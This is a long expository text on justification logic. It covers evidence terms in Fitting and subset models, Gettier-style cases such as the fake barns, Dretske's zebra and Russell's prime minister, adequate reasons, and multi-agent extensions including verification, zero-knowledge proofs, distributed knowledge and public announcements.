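Philosophers call a context *hyperintensional* if replacing a claim in it with a logically equivalent one can turn a truth into a falsehood. M.J. Cresswell pointed out in 1975 that someone may believe one of two equivalent claims and not the other, which is impossible if a claim is just a set of possible worlds. "x is evidence for …" is hyperintensional in all four kinds of model. In Fitting, single-world and modular models, a list or set of formulas can include H and omit G, while subset models need a world like v to distinguish the two.

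Even so, evidence for H can lead to evidence for G. If u is evidence for H → G, then u·x is evidence for G in all four kinds of model. In a subset model, every formula that follows by one step of modus ponens from what s and t support must be true at every world in the set for s·t. This excludes v from the set for u·x.

Lehmann and Studer find this condition cumbersome and also offer a simpler alternative. They add a constant c* that stands for worlds closed under modus ponens, and define s·t as s+t+c*. The application axiom still holds, but a term now records less about the reasoning. For example, if s is evidence for A → B and t is evidence for A, then s·t and t·s are both evidence for B and for A.

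The original models for the weak consistency axiom ¬(t:⊥) required each term's set to include at least one world that obeys classical logic, which rules out t:(A∧¬A). But the axiom does not rule out t:(A∧¬A) for an agent with an empty constant specification, because that agent has no evidence that A∧¬A leads to ⊥. Faroldi and colleagues require only a world where ⊥ is false, and completeness then holds for every constant specification.

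With these additions, subset models differ less from the others than they first appear to. An impossible world amounts to an arbitrary set of formulas, and in Lehmann and Studer's completeness proof the worlds are sets of formulas. Still, some operations, such as measuring probability, are easier with sets of worlds than with sets of formulas.

Subset models can also represent how evidence changes. Lehmann and Studer introduce a term up(P) for the evidence gained by learning P. Suppose someone is in a room where nobody has announced P. Being in the room, r, is evidence that the person has no announcement to support P, so r:¬(up(P):P) is true. Then somebody announces P. Now r is evidence for up(P):P, and the person should drop the old belief. An earlier system, which used sets of formulas, only ever added beliefs. In a subset model, the announcement removes the worlds where P is false from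 the set for up(P). The set for r stays the same, but up(P):P becomes true at the ordinary worlds in it, so r no longer supports the old belief. Beliefs that are not about evidence survive the announcement.

### Awareness of a claim and evidence for it

In the 1980s, Fagin and Halpern had already used a clause much like Fitting's to deal with logical omniscience. In their *awareness models*, each world comes with a list of the formulas that the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows F if F is true at every accessible world and is on the list. If Zoe has never considered G, she does not explicitly know it.

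A Fitting model in effect contains a separate awareness list for every term, and the conditions on the evidence function connect these lists. In an awareness model without such conditions, an agent can explicitly know A∧B while being aware of neither A nor B, and so explicitly know neither. In a Fitting model, t can also be evidence for A∧B and not for A, but if a is evidence for A∧B → A, then a·t is evidence for A.

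The lists also mean different things. Zoe is aware of the possibility that there is no dog whether or not she has a note about it.

Evidence terms do not completely remove logical omniscience, even though remote conclusions need longer terms. Renne (2013) notes in *Comments on Artemov* that in most justification logics the justification is always "out there", even if it is too large for anyone to know. These logics do not specify which justifications an agent actually has, or how the agent gains or loses them.

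### Whether admissibility is arbitrary

Zoe's model doesn't explain why clucking is evidence of a hen. Whoever builds the model enters this into the evidence function, and could instead have entered that clucking is evidence of a dog. The function may therefore seem to stipulate what a theory of justification should explain.

Part of the reply is to accept this, since justification logic is not meant to analyse what makes something evidence. Ordinary epistemic logic treats accessibility the same way. Its models stipulate that Zoe cannot rule out w1, without deriving this from anything about her hearing. The stipulations also have consequences, since u·x must be admissible evidence for G in any model where x is admissible evidence for H and u is admissible evidence for H → G.

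Renne regards the usual operations as one way to reason about justification, not the only correct one. A justification is a story about why something is so, and logicians have mostly studied proofs, which are very well-behaved stories. Renne leaves open how to compare stories by their quality or persuasiveness.

Standefer, Shear and French have a more specific complaint in *Getting some (non-classical) closure with justification logic*. The conditions connect different terms but put almost no constraint on what a single term supports, so t can be evidence for P and not for P∧P. They think this is right for mathematical proofs, since a proof of P is at least one step short of a proof of P∧P. It is also reasonable for the beliefs of ordinary people, who miss consequences. But sometimes we want to know what a person's evidence justifies, whether or not the person has noticed, and if the clucking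 justifies H, it surely also justifies H∧H.

A term should not have to support every classical consequence of what it supports, because the clucking would then be evidence for every tautology. Standefer and colleagues propose a weaker logic, first-degree entailment (FDE), in which a claim can be true, false, both or neither. Nuel Belnap recommended FDE in the 1970s for a computer that receives reports from several sources, which may contradict one another or leave some questions unanswered. In FDE, P entails P∧P and P∨Q, but not Q∨¬Q.

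FDE gives a sensible result for the hen. G entails H, because both halves of G include H. But H does not entail G, because if no source has reported on the dog, D is neither true nor false, and G is then also neither true nor false, even when H is true. Evidence for G is therefore always evidence for H, while the clucking can be evidence for H without being evidence for G.

The proposal would be less suitable for obligations. Since A entails A∨B in FDE, a reason for posting a letter would always be a reason for posting it or burning it, and Ross's paradox would return under any constant specification. Standefer and colleagues intend the rule only for epistemic justification. The rule only extends evidence from some claims to others, so the modeller must still decide that clucking is evidence of a hen.

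## Good and bad reasons for a true belief

An agent in a Fitting model can have evidence t for F, believe F and be right, which makes F a justified true belief. Since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, most philosophers have thought that such a belief is not always knowledge. In Gettier's examples, someone reasons correctly from persuasive evidence and reaches a conclusion that is true only by luck.

The examples depend on why somebody holds a belief. In justification logic, a person can have two reasons for the same claim, written u:F and t:F, and we can ask whether either is good enough for knowledge.

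### A red barn among fakes

One test case comes from Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Fred Dretske's version of it. Someone is driving through a neighbourhood that, unknown to them, is full of papier-mâché barns. They see a barn that happens to be real. Intuitively, the driver does not know that it is a barn, because a fake would have looked the same. But this barn is red and none of the fakes are, so if the driver notices the colour, they seem to know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn.

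This looks like a failure of *closure*, the principle that someone who knows F, and knows that F implies G, also knows G. Let B be "the object in front of me is a barn" and R "the object in front of me is red". In epistemic logic, K_i(B∧R) and K_i(B∧R → B) imply K_i B by the distribution axiom, so nobody can consistently accept the first two and deny the third. Reading the operator as belief removes the contradiction, but then the logic has only one formula for the driver's belief that the object is a barn, whatever the belief is based on.

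Let t:F mean that the driver believes F for reason t. Let u be the driver's impression of a barn, v the impression of a red barn, and a the evidence for the logical truth B∧R → B. The logic must not include factivity, since some of the evidence may be misleading.

1. u:B, assumption
2. v:(B∧R), assumption
3. a:(B∧R → B), assumption
4. a:(B∧R → B) → (v:(B∧R) → [a·v]:B), application axiom
5. v:(B∧R) → [a·v]:B, from 3 and 4
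6. [a·v]:B, from 2 and 5

According to the story, lines 2 and 3 are cases of knowledge and line 1 is not. The derivation ends with [a·v]:B, not u:B, so closure requires only that the driver know B for the reason a·v. The weakness of u is therefore no objection to closure. According to the encyclopedia, a driver who has noticed the colour does know that there is a barn, but not because of the first impression.

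Line 6 shows only that the driver believes B for the reason a·v. The basic logic has no symbol for a reason that is good enough for knowledge. To conclude from lines 2 and 3 that the belief in line 6 is also knowledge, one has to assume that applying one good reason to another yields a good reason, which is the closure principle restated for reasons. The formalization explains how closure can hold despite the barn story, but someone who already doubted closure could accept every line of it.

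### Dretske's case against closure

Dretske did doubt it. In his view, a reason gives someone knowledge of a claim only if it is *conclusive*, meaning roughly that they would not have had the reason if the claim had been false. His best-known example is a visitor to a zoo who sees a zebra. If the animal were not a zebra, it would not look like one, since the pen would probably hold some other animal. So its appearance is a conclusive reason for believing that it is a zebra. But if it were a mule that the zoo had painted with stripes, it would look just as it does now. Its appearance is therefore not a conclusive reason for believing that it is not a painted mule, even though no zebra is a mule.

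Let Z be "it is a zebra" and M "it is a painted mule". Let z, the animal's appearance, be evidence for Z, and let a now be evidence for Z → ¬M. Application gives [a·z]:¬M. Dretske can accept this, because having a reason to believe ¬M doesn't amount to knowing it. He has to reject only the assumption that a·z is good enough for knowledge if a and z are.

His view explains how ordinary visitors can know what is in the pen without having checked for paint. But it also implies that a visitor could truthfully say, "I know that it's a zebra, but I don't know that it isn't a painted mule." Defenders of closure find this absurd. They can hold either that the visitor knows both things or that anyone who cannot rule out the mule does not know that the animal is a zebra.

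The barn is a weaker example for Dretske than the zebra. If there had been no barn, the driver might have been looking at a fake, but not a red one, so he would not have had the impression v. This makes v a conclusive reason, by Dretske's definition, for B as well as for B∧R, while u is not a conclusive reason for B. Once we separate the two impressions, Dretske and the defenders of closure can agree about the barn. Separating reasons does not help with the zebra, because the visitor has only one impression of the animal.

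Justification logic is neutral in this dispute. One could add a list of the pairs of terms and formulas that amount to knowledge, and the application axiom would hold whether or not the list had to be closed under application.

### Russell's prime minister

The barn was real, so the implication u:B → B is true even though u is a poor reason. The truth of such an implication is therefore not enough to make a reason good. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) gives a clearer example. A man believes that the late Prime Minister's surname starts with B. He is right, because the late Prime Minister was Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman. But he believes it because he wrongly thinks the late Prime Minister was Arthur Balfour.

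Let N be the claim about the name, w the wrong reason (Balfour) and r the right reason (Campbell-Bannerman). The encyclopedia starts from three assumptions: w:N, r:N and r:N → N. The third is factivity for the right reason only. If factivity were an axiom for all terms, it would apply to w too, and the logic could not distinguish the two reasons in this way. But even with factivity assumed only for r, one can derive it for w:

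1. r:N, assumption
2. r:N → N, assumption
3. N, from 1 and 2
4. N → (w:N → N), a truth of propositional logic
5. w:N → N, from 3 and 4

The encyclopedia calls this *induced factivity*. Line 5 does not depend on anything about Balfour, and the same derivation would work if w were a coin toss, because any statement implies a claim that is already true.

To separate induced factivity from the real kind, we can drop the assumption r:N and keep w:N and r:N → N. If w:N → N no longer follows, then the derivation must have relied on the right reason. A model with a single world shows that it does not follow:

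- No world is accessible, not even the world itself.
- N is false.
- Every term is admissible evidence for every formula, except that r is not admissible evidence for N.

This model satisfies the conditions on evidence functions, which require only that certain constants and compound terms be evidence for certain formulas. Since r is a variable, they don't require it to be evidence for anything. At the one world, w:N is true because w is admissible evidence for N and there is no accessible world where N is false. The formula r:N is false, so r:N → N is true. But w:N → N is false, because w:N is true and N is false.

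The man in this model believes everything, including contradictions, because no worlds are accessible. His beliefs become consistent if we add a second world where N is true, make it the only world accessible from the first, and leave the evidence unchanged. At the first world, his belief in N is still false, and so is w:N → N.

The test shows which conclusions depend on which assumptions, once somebody has decided that r is reliable. It does not show which reason is right, because if we had assumed w:N → N instead of r:N → N, the same method would have shown that the factivity of r was induced.

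We can learn more by breaking w into its parts. Let y be the man's evidence that Balfour was the late Prime Minister, and e his evidence that if Balfour was the late Prime Minister, the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B. His reason for N is then e·y. The claim supported by e is true but the claim supported by y is false, so the term lets us trace his mistake to y.

### Smith, Jones and ten coins

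Gettier's first example also involves a false step. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, and infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he realises neither. His conclusion is true and justified, but it seems wrong to call it knowledge.

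Artemov formalized the example in 2008. As the encyclopedia notes, logicians have used this kind of formalization to find hidden assumptions and remove redundancies. Both turn up when one writes out Smith's inference. Let s be his evidence for Job(Jones), "Jones will get the job", and t his evidence for Coins(Jones), "Jones has ten coins in his pocket". Following Russell's theory of descriptions, "the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket" means that exactly one man will get the job and that he has ten coins. With only two applicants, this amounts to:

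> A: either Jones alone will get the job and Jones has ten coins, or Smith alone will get the job and Smith has ten coins.

A does not follow from Job(Jones) and Coins(Jones), because the company might hire both men. Smith also needs evidence, x, for a further claim U, that they will not both get the job. One might think that "Jones is the man who will get the job" already includes this. In that case, whatever convinced Smith that Jones would be hired must also support U. With U added, the inference is valid:

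> Job(Jones) → (Coins(Jones) → (U → A))

This is a theorem, so if Smith accepts the axioms of logic, internalization provides a term d that is evidence for it. Applying d to the three pieces of evidence gives

> [((d·s)·t)·x]:A

The example also tacitly assumes that Smith and Jones are different people and that everyone is aware of this. If they were the same man, Smith's belief about who would be hired would be true. Gettier does not state that Jones has ten coins, only that Smith has strong evidence for it. Artemov assumes that Jones has them, but this makes no difference to the argument. Adding more applicants would make the formulas longer but would not change the argument either.

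The coins are redundant in the example. Suppose Smith infers from Job(Jones) that Jones or Smith will get the job. If b is evidence for the logical step, then b·s is evidence for the conclusion. The conclusion is true because Smith will get the job. He has a justification for the conclusion but still does not know it. This version needs neither U nor a theory of what "the man who" means.

In both versions the problem is s, the only piece of evidence that supports a false claim. The coin count may have been accurate, and the logic is sound. If Smith replaced s with good evidence that he himself would be hired, and t with a count of his own coins, an argument of the same form would give him knowledge of A.

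### Reasons that support only truths

If the trouble comes from reasons that support falsehoods, one remedy is to keep defining knowledge as justified true belief but demand better justifications. Baltag, Renne and Smets call evidence *conclusive* if it is completely trustworthy. (Dretske uses the word differently, for a relation between a reason and a particular claim.) Their logic distinguishes whether someone has a piece of evidence, whether it is admissible for a claim, and whether it is good. Smith has s, and s is admissible evidence that Jones will get the job, but s is not good, because completely trustworthy evidence would not support a falsehood. Egré, Marty and Renne (2014) note in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief* that this work combines justification logic with belief revision theory, which studies how people should change their minds when they learn something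 new.

Egré, Marty and Renne's own proposal is simpler, and has no operation for combining reasons. They call a reason *adequate* if it is good in a sense that guarantees that everything it supports is true. A reason symbol r can stand alone as a formula, meaning "r is adequate", and r:F means "r supports F". The main axiom is

> r:F → (r → F)

If r supports F and r is adequate, then F is true. Factivity requires only that r supports F.

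The logic also has a belief operator, Bel. A person can believe that a reason supports a claim without trusting the reason. In the conference paper *Knowledge, Justification and Reason-Based Belief*, Egré, Marty and Renne describe John, who works out that 2+2=4 but has doubts about his ability to calculate. He believes that his calculation r supports the answer, Bel(r:F), but does not yet believe that r is adequate, Bel r. If a teacher he trusts tells him that the calculation is correct, he comes to believe that r is adequate, and so believes the answer on the basis of r.

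There are now two kinds of justified true belief:

> Internal: Bel(r:F) ∧ Bel r ∧ F
>
> External: Bel(r:F) ∧ Bel r ∧ r

Internal and external justified true belief both require the agent to believe that r supports F and that r is adequate. The internal kind also requires that F is true, and the external kind also requires that r really is adequate. External justified true belief implies that F is true as well, because the conference paper has a further axiom that an adequate reason really supports whatever the agent believes it supports. Under the proposal, an agent knows F if, for at least one reason r, the agent has an external justified true belief in F.

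Gettier's second example shows the difference between internal and external justified true belief. Smith has persuasive evidence r that Jones owns a Ford. He picks Barcelona at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown is in Barcelona. Smith has an internal justified true belief, since he trusts r, thinks it supports the conclusion, and is right about the conclusion. If r were adequate, Jones would own a Ford. He does not, so r is not adequate, and Smith has no external justified true belief based on r.

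The fake barns are harder, because the driver's first impression need not support anything false. Egré and colleagues still deny that it must be adequate, because the same impression would have supported a falsehood if the driver had stopped in front of a fake. Adequacy therefore has to mean more than supporting only truths, but the axioms do not specify what else it requires. They allow the impression to be either adequate or inadequate, so one can treat it as adequate for a driver in ordinary countryside and inadequate for a driver among fakes, even if the two drivers have exactly the same beliefs.

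For Dretske, the zebra's appearance can be conclusive for one claim and not for another, whereas Egré and colleagues treat adequacy as a property of the reason itself. This difference affects closure. If the visitor knows Z because of the animal's appearance, and believes that the same reason supports Z → ¬M, then the visitor also knows ¬M. Closure can still fail when F and F → G rest on separate reasons, because the agent may not have put the two together. The 2014 paper removes this kind of failure with a "master reason" that pools everything the agent accepts. Dretske's objection is different, since his visitor can draw the inference and still not know the conclusion.

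### The price of infallible reasons

*Knowledge, Justification, and Adequate Reasons*, the published account of the theory, accepts that the theory is a form of infallibilism, the view that knowledge requires reasons that cannot support anything false. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that theories of this type face a dilemma. If a justified belief can be false, there will be Gettier cases, and the theory must either deny that justified true belief is enough for knowledge or accept that people in those cases have knowledge. If a justified belief cannot be false, justification is not independent of truth. Egré and colleagues admit that they come close to the second option, but reply that some independence remains, because a reason that supports only truths may still be inadequate. The theory can therefore distinguish a belief based on an adequate reason from one that is true by luck.

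The requirement may be too strict for everyday knowledge. Someone looks at a watch that shows 2:58 pm when the time is really 2:56, and concludes that they are not late for a 7 pm meeting. Surely they know this, but their reason also supports the false claim that it is 2:58, so it is inadequate. Egré and colleagues doubt that the best answer is to deny that the person knows. They suggest that the person really believes that it is *around* 2:58, which is true. They also consider judging a reason only by the claims that are relevant in the context. They leave this restriction out of the definition but accept it for ordinary talk about knowledge.

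A biography of Lincoln with one wrong date supports a falsehood, so on the strict definition the book is an inadequate reason for believing that he was tall. One can avoid this by counting each page as a separate reason, or by ignoring the date when the question is about height. But if adequacy depends on which claims are relevant, it is no longer a property of the reason alone, and the theory moves closer to Dretske's.

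The definition may also be too weak, because it requires only one adequate reason. Suppose someone proves that a certain number of the form 2ⁿ − 1 is prime, and later comes to believe wrongly that all such numbers are prime. They now have a good reason and a bad one for the same belief. Egré and colleagues think this person still knows that the number is prime, because they would still have the proof if they discovered their mistake. Similarly, the driver who notices the red paint would still have a·v if u turned out to be worthless.

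A harder case is someone who believes that a university department with 20 members has a logician. An official document gives them one adequate reason, but they also have 19 inadequate ones, each wrongly suggesting that a different member is a logician. Egré and colleagues count this belief as knowledge too, though they expect intuitions to differ. They propose a stricter notion, "robust knowledge", for people whose reasons for a claim are all adequate.

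### Who decides which reasons are good

In all these examples, somebody outside the logic decides which reasons are good. The barn story specifies that v gives knowledge and u does not. The analysis of Russell's example assumes that r is factive, and Egré and colleagues leave adequacy undefined. A critic can object that this assumes what a theory of knowledge is supposed to explain. If "adequate" just meant "good enough to make a true belief knowledge", the definition of knowledge would be circular.

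Egré and colleagues accept that they have not ruled this out, but they think it may be possible to define adequacy without mentioning knowledge, perhaps in terms of what makes a claim true. Formal proofs are an encouraging example because one can check whether a proof is correct just by looking at its symbols, though there is no comparable test for photographs or an employer's word.

On this theory, an agent can know F because of an adequate reason r without knowing that r is adequate. To know that r is adequate, the agent would need an adequate reason for believing it. The inspection operation does not supply one, because inadequate evidence can also pass inspection.

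The best reply to the critic is that the logic locates the fault in a line of reasoning, which a label on the final belief would not do. Egré and colleagues describe Artemov's treatment of Gettier, Goldman and Kripke as a way to track what goes wrong in specific arguments. In the term ((d·s)·t)·x, the fault is in s, so every conclusion that Smith draws from s is suspect, while those he draws only from t are not. Locating the fault only requires knowing which of Smith's starting points are true.

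The reply works less well for the fake barns. The driver's first impression, u, has no parts, and the driver does not rely on a false premise. The same impression would have been good enough in ordinary countryside. It is a bad reason here because of the fakes, which the term u does not record, so the modeler has to add that information separately.

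## Evidence that belongs to individual agents

A Swiss newspaper forecasts a sunny day in Bern. The newspaper is evidence of this for an agent in Bern who reads German, but not for an agent in Calgary who does not. The assertion t:F cannot express this difference because it does not specify whose evidence t is.

One remedy is to add the agent's name and write [t]_i F. *A logic of interactive proofs* (Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer, 2021) does this for two agents who share the same terms. Each agent has a separate evidence function, so t can be admissible evidence for F for one agent but not for the other.

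A stricter remedy gives the agents separate terms as well. The newspaper is then represented by x₁ for the agent in Bern and by x₂ for the agent in Calgary, and what x₁ supports implies nothing about what x₂ supports. If evidence passes from one agent to the other, an operation in the term has to record the transfer.

### The Logic of Proofs for several agents

The logic LP_h uses the stricter approach for h agents. Each agent i has its own variables, constants and copy of the operations ·, + and !. In [t]_i F, t must be a term of agent i, but F can be any formula, including one about another agent's evidence. So [s]_2([t]_1 F) is well formed if s is a term of agent 2 and t is a term of agent 1, but [x₁]_2 F is not, because x₁ is a variable of agent 1.

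The axioms are those of classical propositional logic plus, for each agent, a copy of the LP axioms for application, sum, factivity and inspection. For agent i, factivity is [t]_i F → F and inspection is [t]_i F → [!t]_i([t]_i F). With one agent, the system is LP. Yavorskaya's *Multi-agent Explicit Knowledge* studies the case of two agents. Her constant specification contains mixed chains such as [c]_1([d]_2 A), where A is an axiom, so agent 1 accepts that agent 2 accepts A. She describes this as the assumption that all axioms are common knowledge. Otherwise, the two agents do not communicate.

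The models are Fitting models for LP with a separate accessibility relation for each agent, and whether [t]_i F is true depends on the worlds accessible to agent i.

An earlier example relied on the fact that nobody can know that someone else knows F without also knowing F. In LP_h this fact comes with a term. Suppose that agent 2 has evidence s that t is agent 1's evidence for F, and accepts the factivity of agent 1's evidence by a constant c:

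1. [s]_2([t]_1 F), assumption
2. [c]_2([t]_1 F → F), from the constant specification
3. [c·s]_2 F, from 1 and 2 by application

If F is "it is sunny in Bern", the term c·s shows that agent 2 relies on agent 1's evidence and has not looked at the sky over Bern.

The logic does not guarantee that agent 2 has any such s. Yavorskaya points out that if x is a variable of agent 1 and P is a sentence letter, then [x]_1 P → [t]_2 P is not a theorem for any term t. Yet [t]_1 F is a theorem for some t if and only if [s]_2 F is a theorem for some s. Both agents can justify every theorem from their constants, but the logic does not give agent 2 the evidence that agent 1 gets by looking through the window.

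### Checking another agent's evidence and taking it over

Yavorskaya adds two ways for evidence to pass from agent 1 to agent 2. In *verification*, agent 2 checks agent 1's evidence:

> [t]_1 F → [!₁²t]_2([t]_1 F)

In *conversion*, agent 2 takes the evidence over:

> [t]_1 F → [↑₁²t]_2 F

The subscript and superscript show the direction, from agent 1 to agent 2. The term !₁²t is evidence that t supports F for agent 1, while ↑₁²t is evidence for F itself. An English translation of the newspaper would be a conversion, while a translator's certificate that the German text forecasts sunshine would be closer to a verification.

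*NEXP-completeness and Universal Hardness Results for Justification Logic* notes that ordinary inspection is the special case of verification in which an agent checks their own evidence. Its logics specify separately which agents can verify whose evidence and which can convert it into their own. Conversion keeps the same term, so if agent 2 can convert agent 1's evidence, [t]_1 F implies [t]_2 F. This is simpler, but the term no longer shows that the evidence came from another agent.

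Although the two axioms look different, each operation can do the work of the other in Yavorskaya's systems. Verification yields evidence for F by the derivation given above, with !₁²t in place of s:

> [t]_1 F → [c·(!₁²t)]_2 F

In the other direction, agent 1 first inspects t, which gives [!t]_1([t]_1 F). Agent 2 then takes over the result of the inspection:

> [t]_1 F → [↑₁²(!t)]_2([t]_1 F)

Without terms, verification becomes K_1 F → K_2 K_1 F and conversion becomes K_1 F → K_2 F. If S4 holds for both agents, these two principles are equivalent, for the same reasons. Yavorskaya proves that both of her one-way systems have the same counterpart in epistemic logic, S4 for each agent plus K_1 F → K_2 F, so only the terms distinguish verification from conversion.

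K_1 F → K_2 F is a strong principle because it applies to every F, so agent 2 knows everything that agent 1 knows. This suits an auditor with access to all of a company's files better than a friend who is told only some things. If verification works in both directions, the two agents know exactly the same things. Each also knows what the other knows, and so on, so whatever either knows is common knowledge between them.

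In a Fitting model, the principle requires that every world accessible to agent 2 also be accessible to agent 1. Yavorskaya's definition of these models omits this condition, but conversion can fail without it. Suppose F is true at w and false at v, and every term is admissible evidence for every formula at both worlds. From w, agent 1 can access only w, while agent 2 can access both. Then [t]_1 F is true at w, but [↑₁²t]_2 F is false because agent 2 can access v, where F is false. Her single-world models do not have this problem because agent 2 has no other world to consider.

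Interaction also affects how hard it is to compute with these logics. Yavorskaya's system without communication is decidable. *NEXP-completeness and Universal Hardness Results for Justification Logic* shows that, for some logics in which agents interact, deciding whether a formula can be true is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a machine that can guess can solve in exponential time.

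### The observer and the object agent

The proof that verification yields conversion relies on factivity. If agent 1's evidence can mislead, agent 2 can verify it without converting it into evidence of its own. For example, a juror may understand why a witness believes something without believing it.

In 2010, Artemov examined a case of this kind with two agents: an *object agent*, who holds beliefs for various reasons, and an *observer*, who reasons about them. According to *Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge*, the observer has enough evidence to reproduce the object agent's thinking, but the object agent cannot reproduce the observer's.

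The object agent has two reasons for a true claim N, one correct and one not, like r and w in Russell's example of the Prime Minister's name. Both [r]_1 N and [w]_1 N are true. The object agent's logic does not include factivity, and nothing in it distinguishes the factive reason from the other. The observer can tell them apart by analysing the structure of the terms.

The observer's reasoning might go like this. The wrong reason w has the form e·y, where y is the man's evidence for A, "Balfour was the late Prime Minister". The observer has evidence p that y is the man's evidence for A, and evidence q, from a history book, that A is false. Let d be the observer's evidence for a truth of propositional logic:

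> [y]_1 A → (¬A → ¬([y]_1 A → A))

Applying d to p and then to q gives

> [(d·p)·q]_2 ¬([y]_1 A → A)

The observer therefore has evidence that y is not factive for A. The man cannot construct the same argument because he has no evidence against A. In LP_h, the observer could not be in this position because [p]_2([y]_1 A) would give the observer evidence for A, which contradicts q.

Adding the second agent partly answers the complaint that somebody outside the logic has to decide which reasons are good. The person who decides is now an agent in the logic and has to produce evidence, such as q, for the verdict. But the verdict is only as reliable as p and q. If the history book is wrong, the observer has misjudged the man, and finding this out would take more evidence or another observer.

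### Proving that one knows something without revealing how

Agent 2 may also learn that agent 1 knows F without ever seeing agent 1's evidence. Cryptographers have designed procedures for this, known as *zero-knowledge proofs*. Suppose that a prover, P, has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. Let F be the claim that the map has such a colouring, and let t be the prover's colouring. Showing the map to a verifier, V, would prove F but also reveal t. A standard procedure avoids this:

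1. P swaps the three colours at random, so that, for example, all red countries become blue and all blue ones red. P then covers every country.
2. V chooses a border, and P uncovers the countries on either side of it.
3. V checks that their colours differ. Then P covers the map again, with a new random swap, for the next round.

Suppose the map has ten borders. If P has no correct colouring, then in each round at least one border has the same colour on both sides, and V has at least a one in ten chance of finding such a border. The chance that P passes 200 rounds is less than one in a billion. But in each round V sees only two different colours chosen at random, which V could have produced without P.

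The logic of Lehnherr and colleagues leaves out the details of the procedure. It has a term f_t^n for the verifier's view of a run in which the prover uses t, where n measures the complexity of the run. If F is a claim for which such a procedure exists, three axioms hold for every sufficiently large n:

- **Completeness.** If [t]_P F, then [f_t^n]_V K_P F has a probability of at least 1 − 1/n^k.
- **Soundness.** If not [t]_P F, then [f_t^n]_V K_P F has a probability of at most 1/n^k.
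- **Zero knowledge.** If [t]_P F, then [f_t^n]_V([t]_P F) has a probability of at most 1/n^k.

For every whole number k, the probability of failure eventually falls below 1/nᵏ, though a larger k may require a larger n. The logic also includes an ideal run of infinite complexity, for which the probabilities are infinitely close to 1 or 0.

By the completeness axiom, V very probably has evidence for K_P F, meaning that P knows the map can be coloured. By the zero-knowledge axiom, V very probably does not have evidence for [t]_P F, which would mean that V had learned P's colouring. Without evidence terms, one could write K_V K_P F, but that is also true if P simply shows V the map.

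V also learns F. If c is evidence for K_P F → F, then c·f_t^n is evidence for F whenever f_t^n is evidence for K_P F. Agent 2 learned about the weather in Bern by the same step. V gets the evidence differently than in Yavorskaya's verification, which Lehnherr and colleagues compare to a prover sending t as a certificate for the verifier to check. After that check, V has evidence for [t]_P F, which a zero-knowledge proof must prevent.

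Their third axiom is weaker than the usual definition of zero knowledge, which requires that V could have produced a convincing record of the conversation without P, as in the map example. The logic cannot express this requirement because it has no way to express that two terms are indistinguishable. Lehnherr and colleagues therefore call a protocol *evidentially* zero-knowledge if the verifier has only a negligible chance of learning the prover's evidence. A procedure that revealed half of the colouring might meet this condition but would fail the usual one.

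The soundness axiom also fits awkwardly with factivity. Its small probability is supposed to cover the case where a dishonest prover gets through every round by chance, leaving V convinced that P knows F when P does not. But the logic has factivity for both agents, so [f_t^n]_V K_P F can only be true if P does know F. In the logic, then, a fooled verifier has no evidence that P knows F, however convincing the run was. Dropping factivity for V would describe this case better, but V's knowledge of F would then no longer follow so easily.

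### Evidence pooled in a group

Verification and conversion move evidence from one agent to another. Another question is what the agents could justify by pooling all their evidence. In epistemic logic, a group has *distributed knowledge* of F, written D F, if F is true at every world that none of its members can rule out. The characteristic axiom of distributed knowledge is K_i F → D F, which means that the group has distributed knowledge of whatever any member knows.

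*Distributed Knowledge Justification Logics* (2014) adds evidence to this notion. There, [t]_D F means that every agent would accept t as evidence for F once the group had pooled what its members know and their reasons for it. The counterpart of the characteristic axiom is

> [t]_i F → [t]_D F

Suppose that agent 1 has seen that it is sunny in Bern and agent 2 has seen that it is sunny in Calgary, but they have not spoken. Let x be agent 1's evidence for F and y agent 2's evidence for G. Neither agent has evidence for F∧G. By the axiom, however, both [x]_D F and [y]_D G are true. If c is the group's evidence for F → (G → F∧G), two applications give

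> [(c·x)·y]_D(F∧G)

The term is the same as it would be for one person who checks both places, but its parts come from different people. It shows what each would have to tell the other, whereas D(F∧G) does not show who knows what.

Adding evidence for distributed knowledge does not change what the logic proves about individual agents. *Distributed Knowledge Justification Logics* also identifies a class of Fitting models that satisfy the principle of full communication, the expected condition that members of a group can work out whatever the group knows by telling one another what they know. Some models violate this principle because the members can jointly rule out worlds and so establish a claim that does not follow from any formulas they know.

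### Announcements and discarded evidence

Distributed knowledge concerns what agents could learn from one another. Logicians add operators for events to describe what happens when agents do communicate. The formula [A]F means that F is true after A is publicly announced. In the standard logic of announcements, an agent believes F after hearing A if and only if the agent already believed that, if A is true, F will be true after the announcement.

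For a single agent with evidence t, one version of this principle is

> [A](t:F) ↔ t:(A → [A]F)

Suppose Zoe has evidence t that if the gate is open, the dog will be able to get into the yard even after everybody has been told about the gate. A neighbour then announces that the gate is open. By the axiom, t is now evidence that the dog can get in. But Zoe's conclusion also depends on the announcement, and t contains no record of it. A second approach adds operations on terms that mark evidence as updated by an announcement. This preserves the record but makes the logic more complicated.

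Bucheli, Kuznets and Studer (2012), in *Realizing Public Announcements by Justifications*, present a logic of each kind: JPAL, with unchanged terms, and OPAL, with the extra operations. Replacing the terms in either logic with belief operators gives the standard logic of announcements. For JPAL, they could also do the reverse, replacing belief operators with terms, for part of the standard logic. Whether this is possible for OPAL was still an open question.

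Communication can also affect evidence in ways other than announcements. *Argument evaluation in multi-agent justification logics* uses awareness to represent which arguments are available to an agent and what the agent hears from outside advisers. Renne combined justification logic for several agents with a general logic of communication and added events in which agents eliminate evidence that turns out to be unreliable.

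If agent 1 discards a piece of evidence x, the basic requirement is that [x]_1 F be false afterwards for every F. The structure of terms then helps determine what else the agent must give up. A conclusion that rests only on s·x loses its support, but x+y can still be evidence for F if y supports F without x. A list of beliefs would not contain this information, since it would include F whether or not F had support apart from x.

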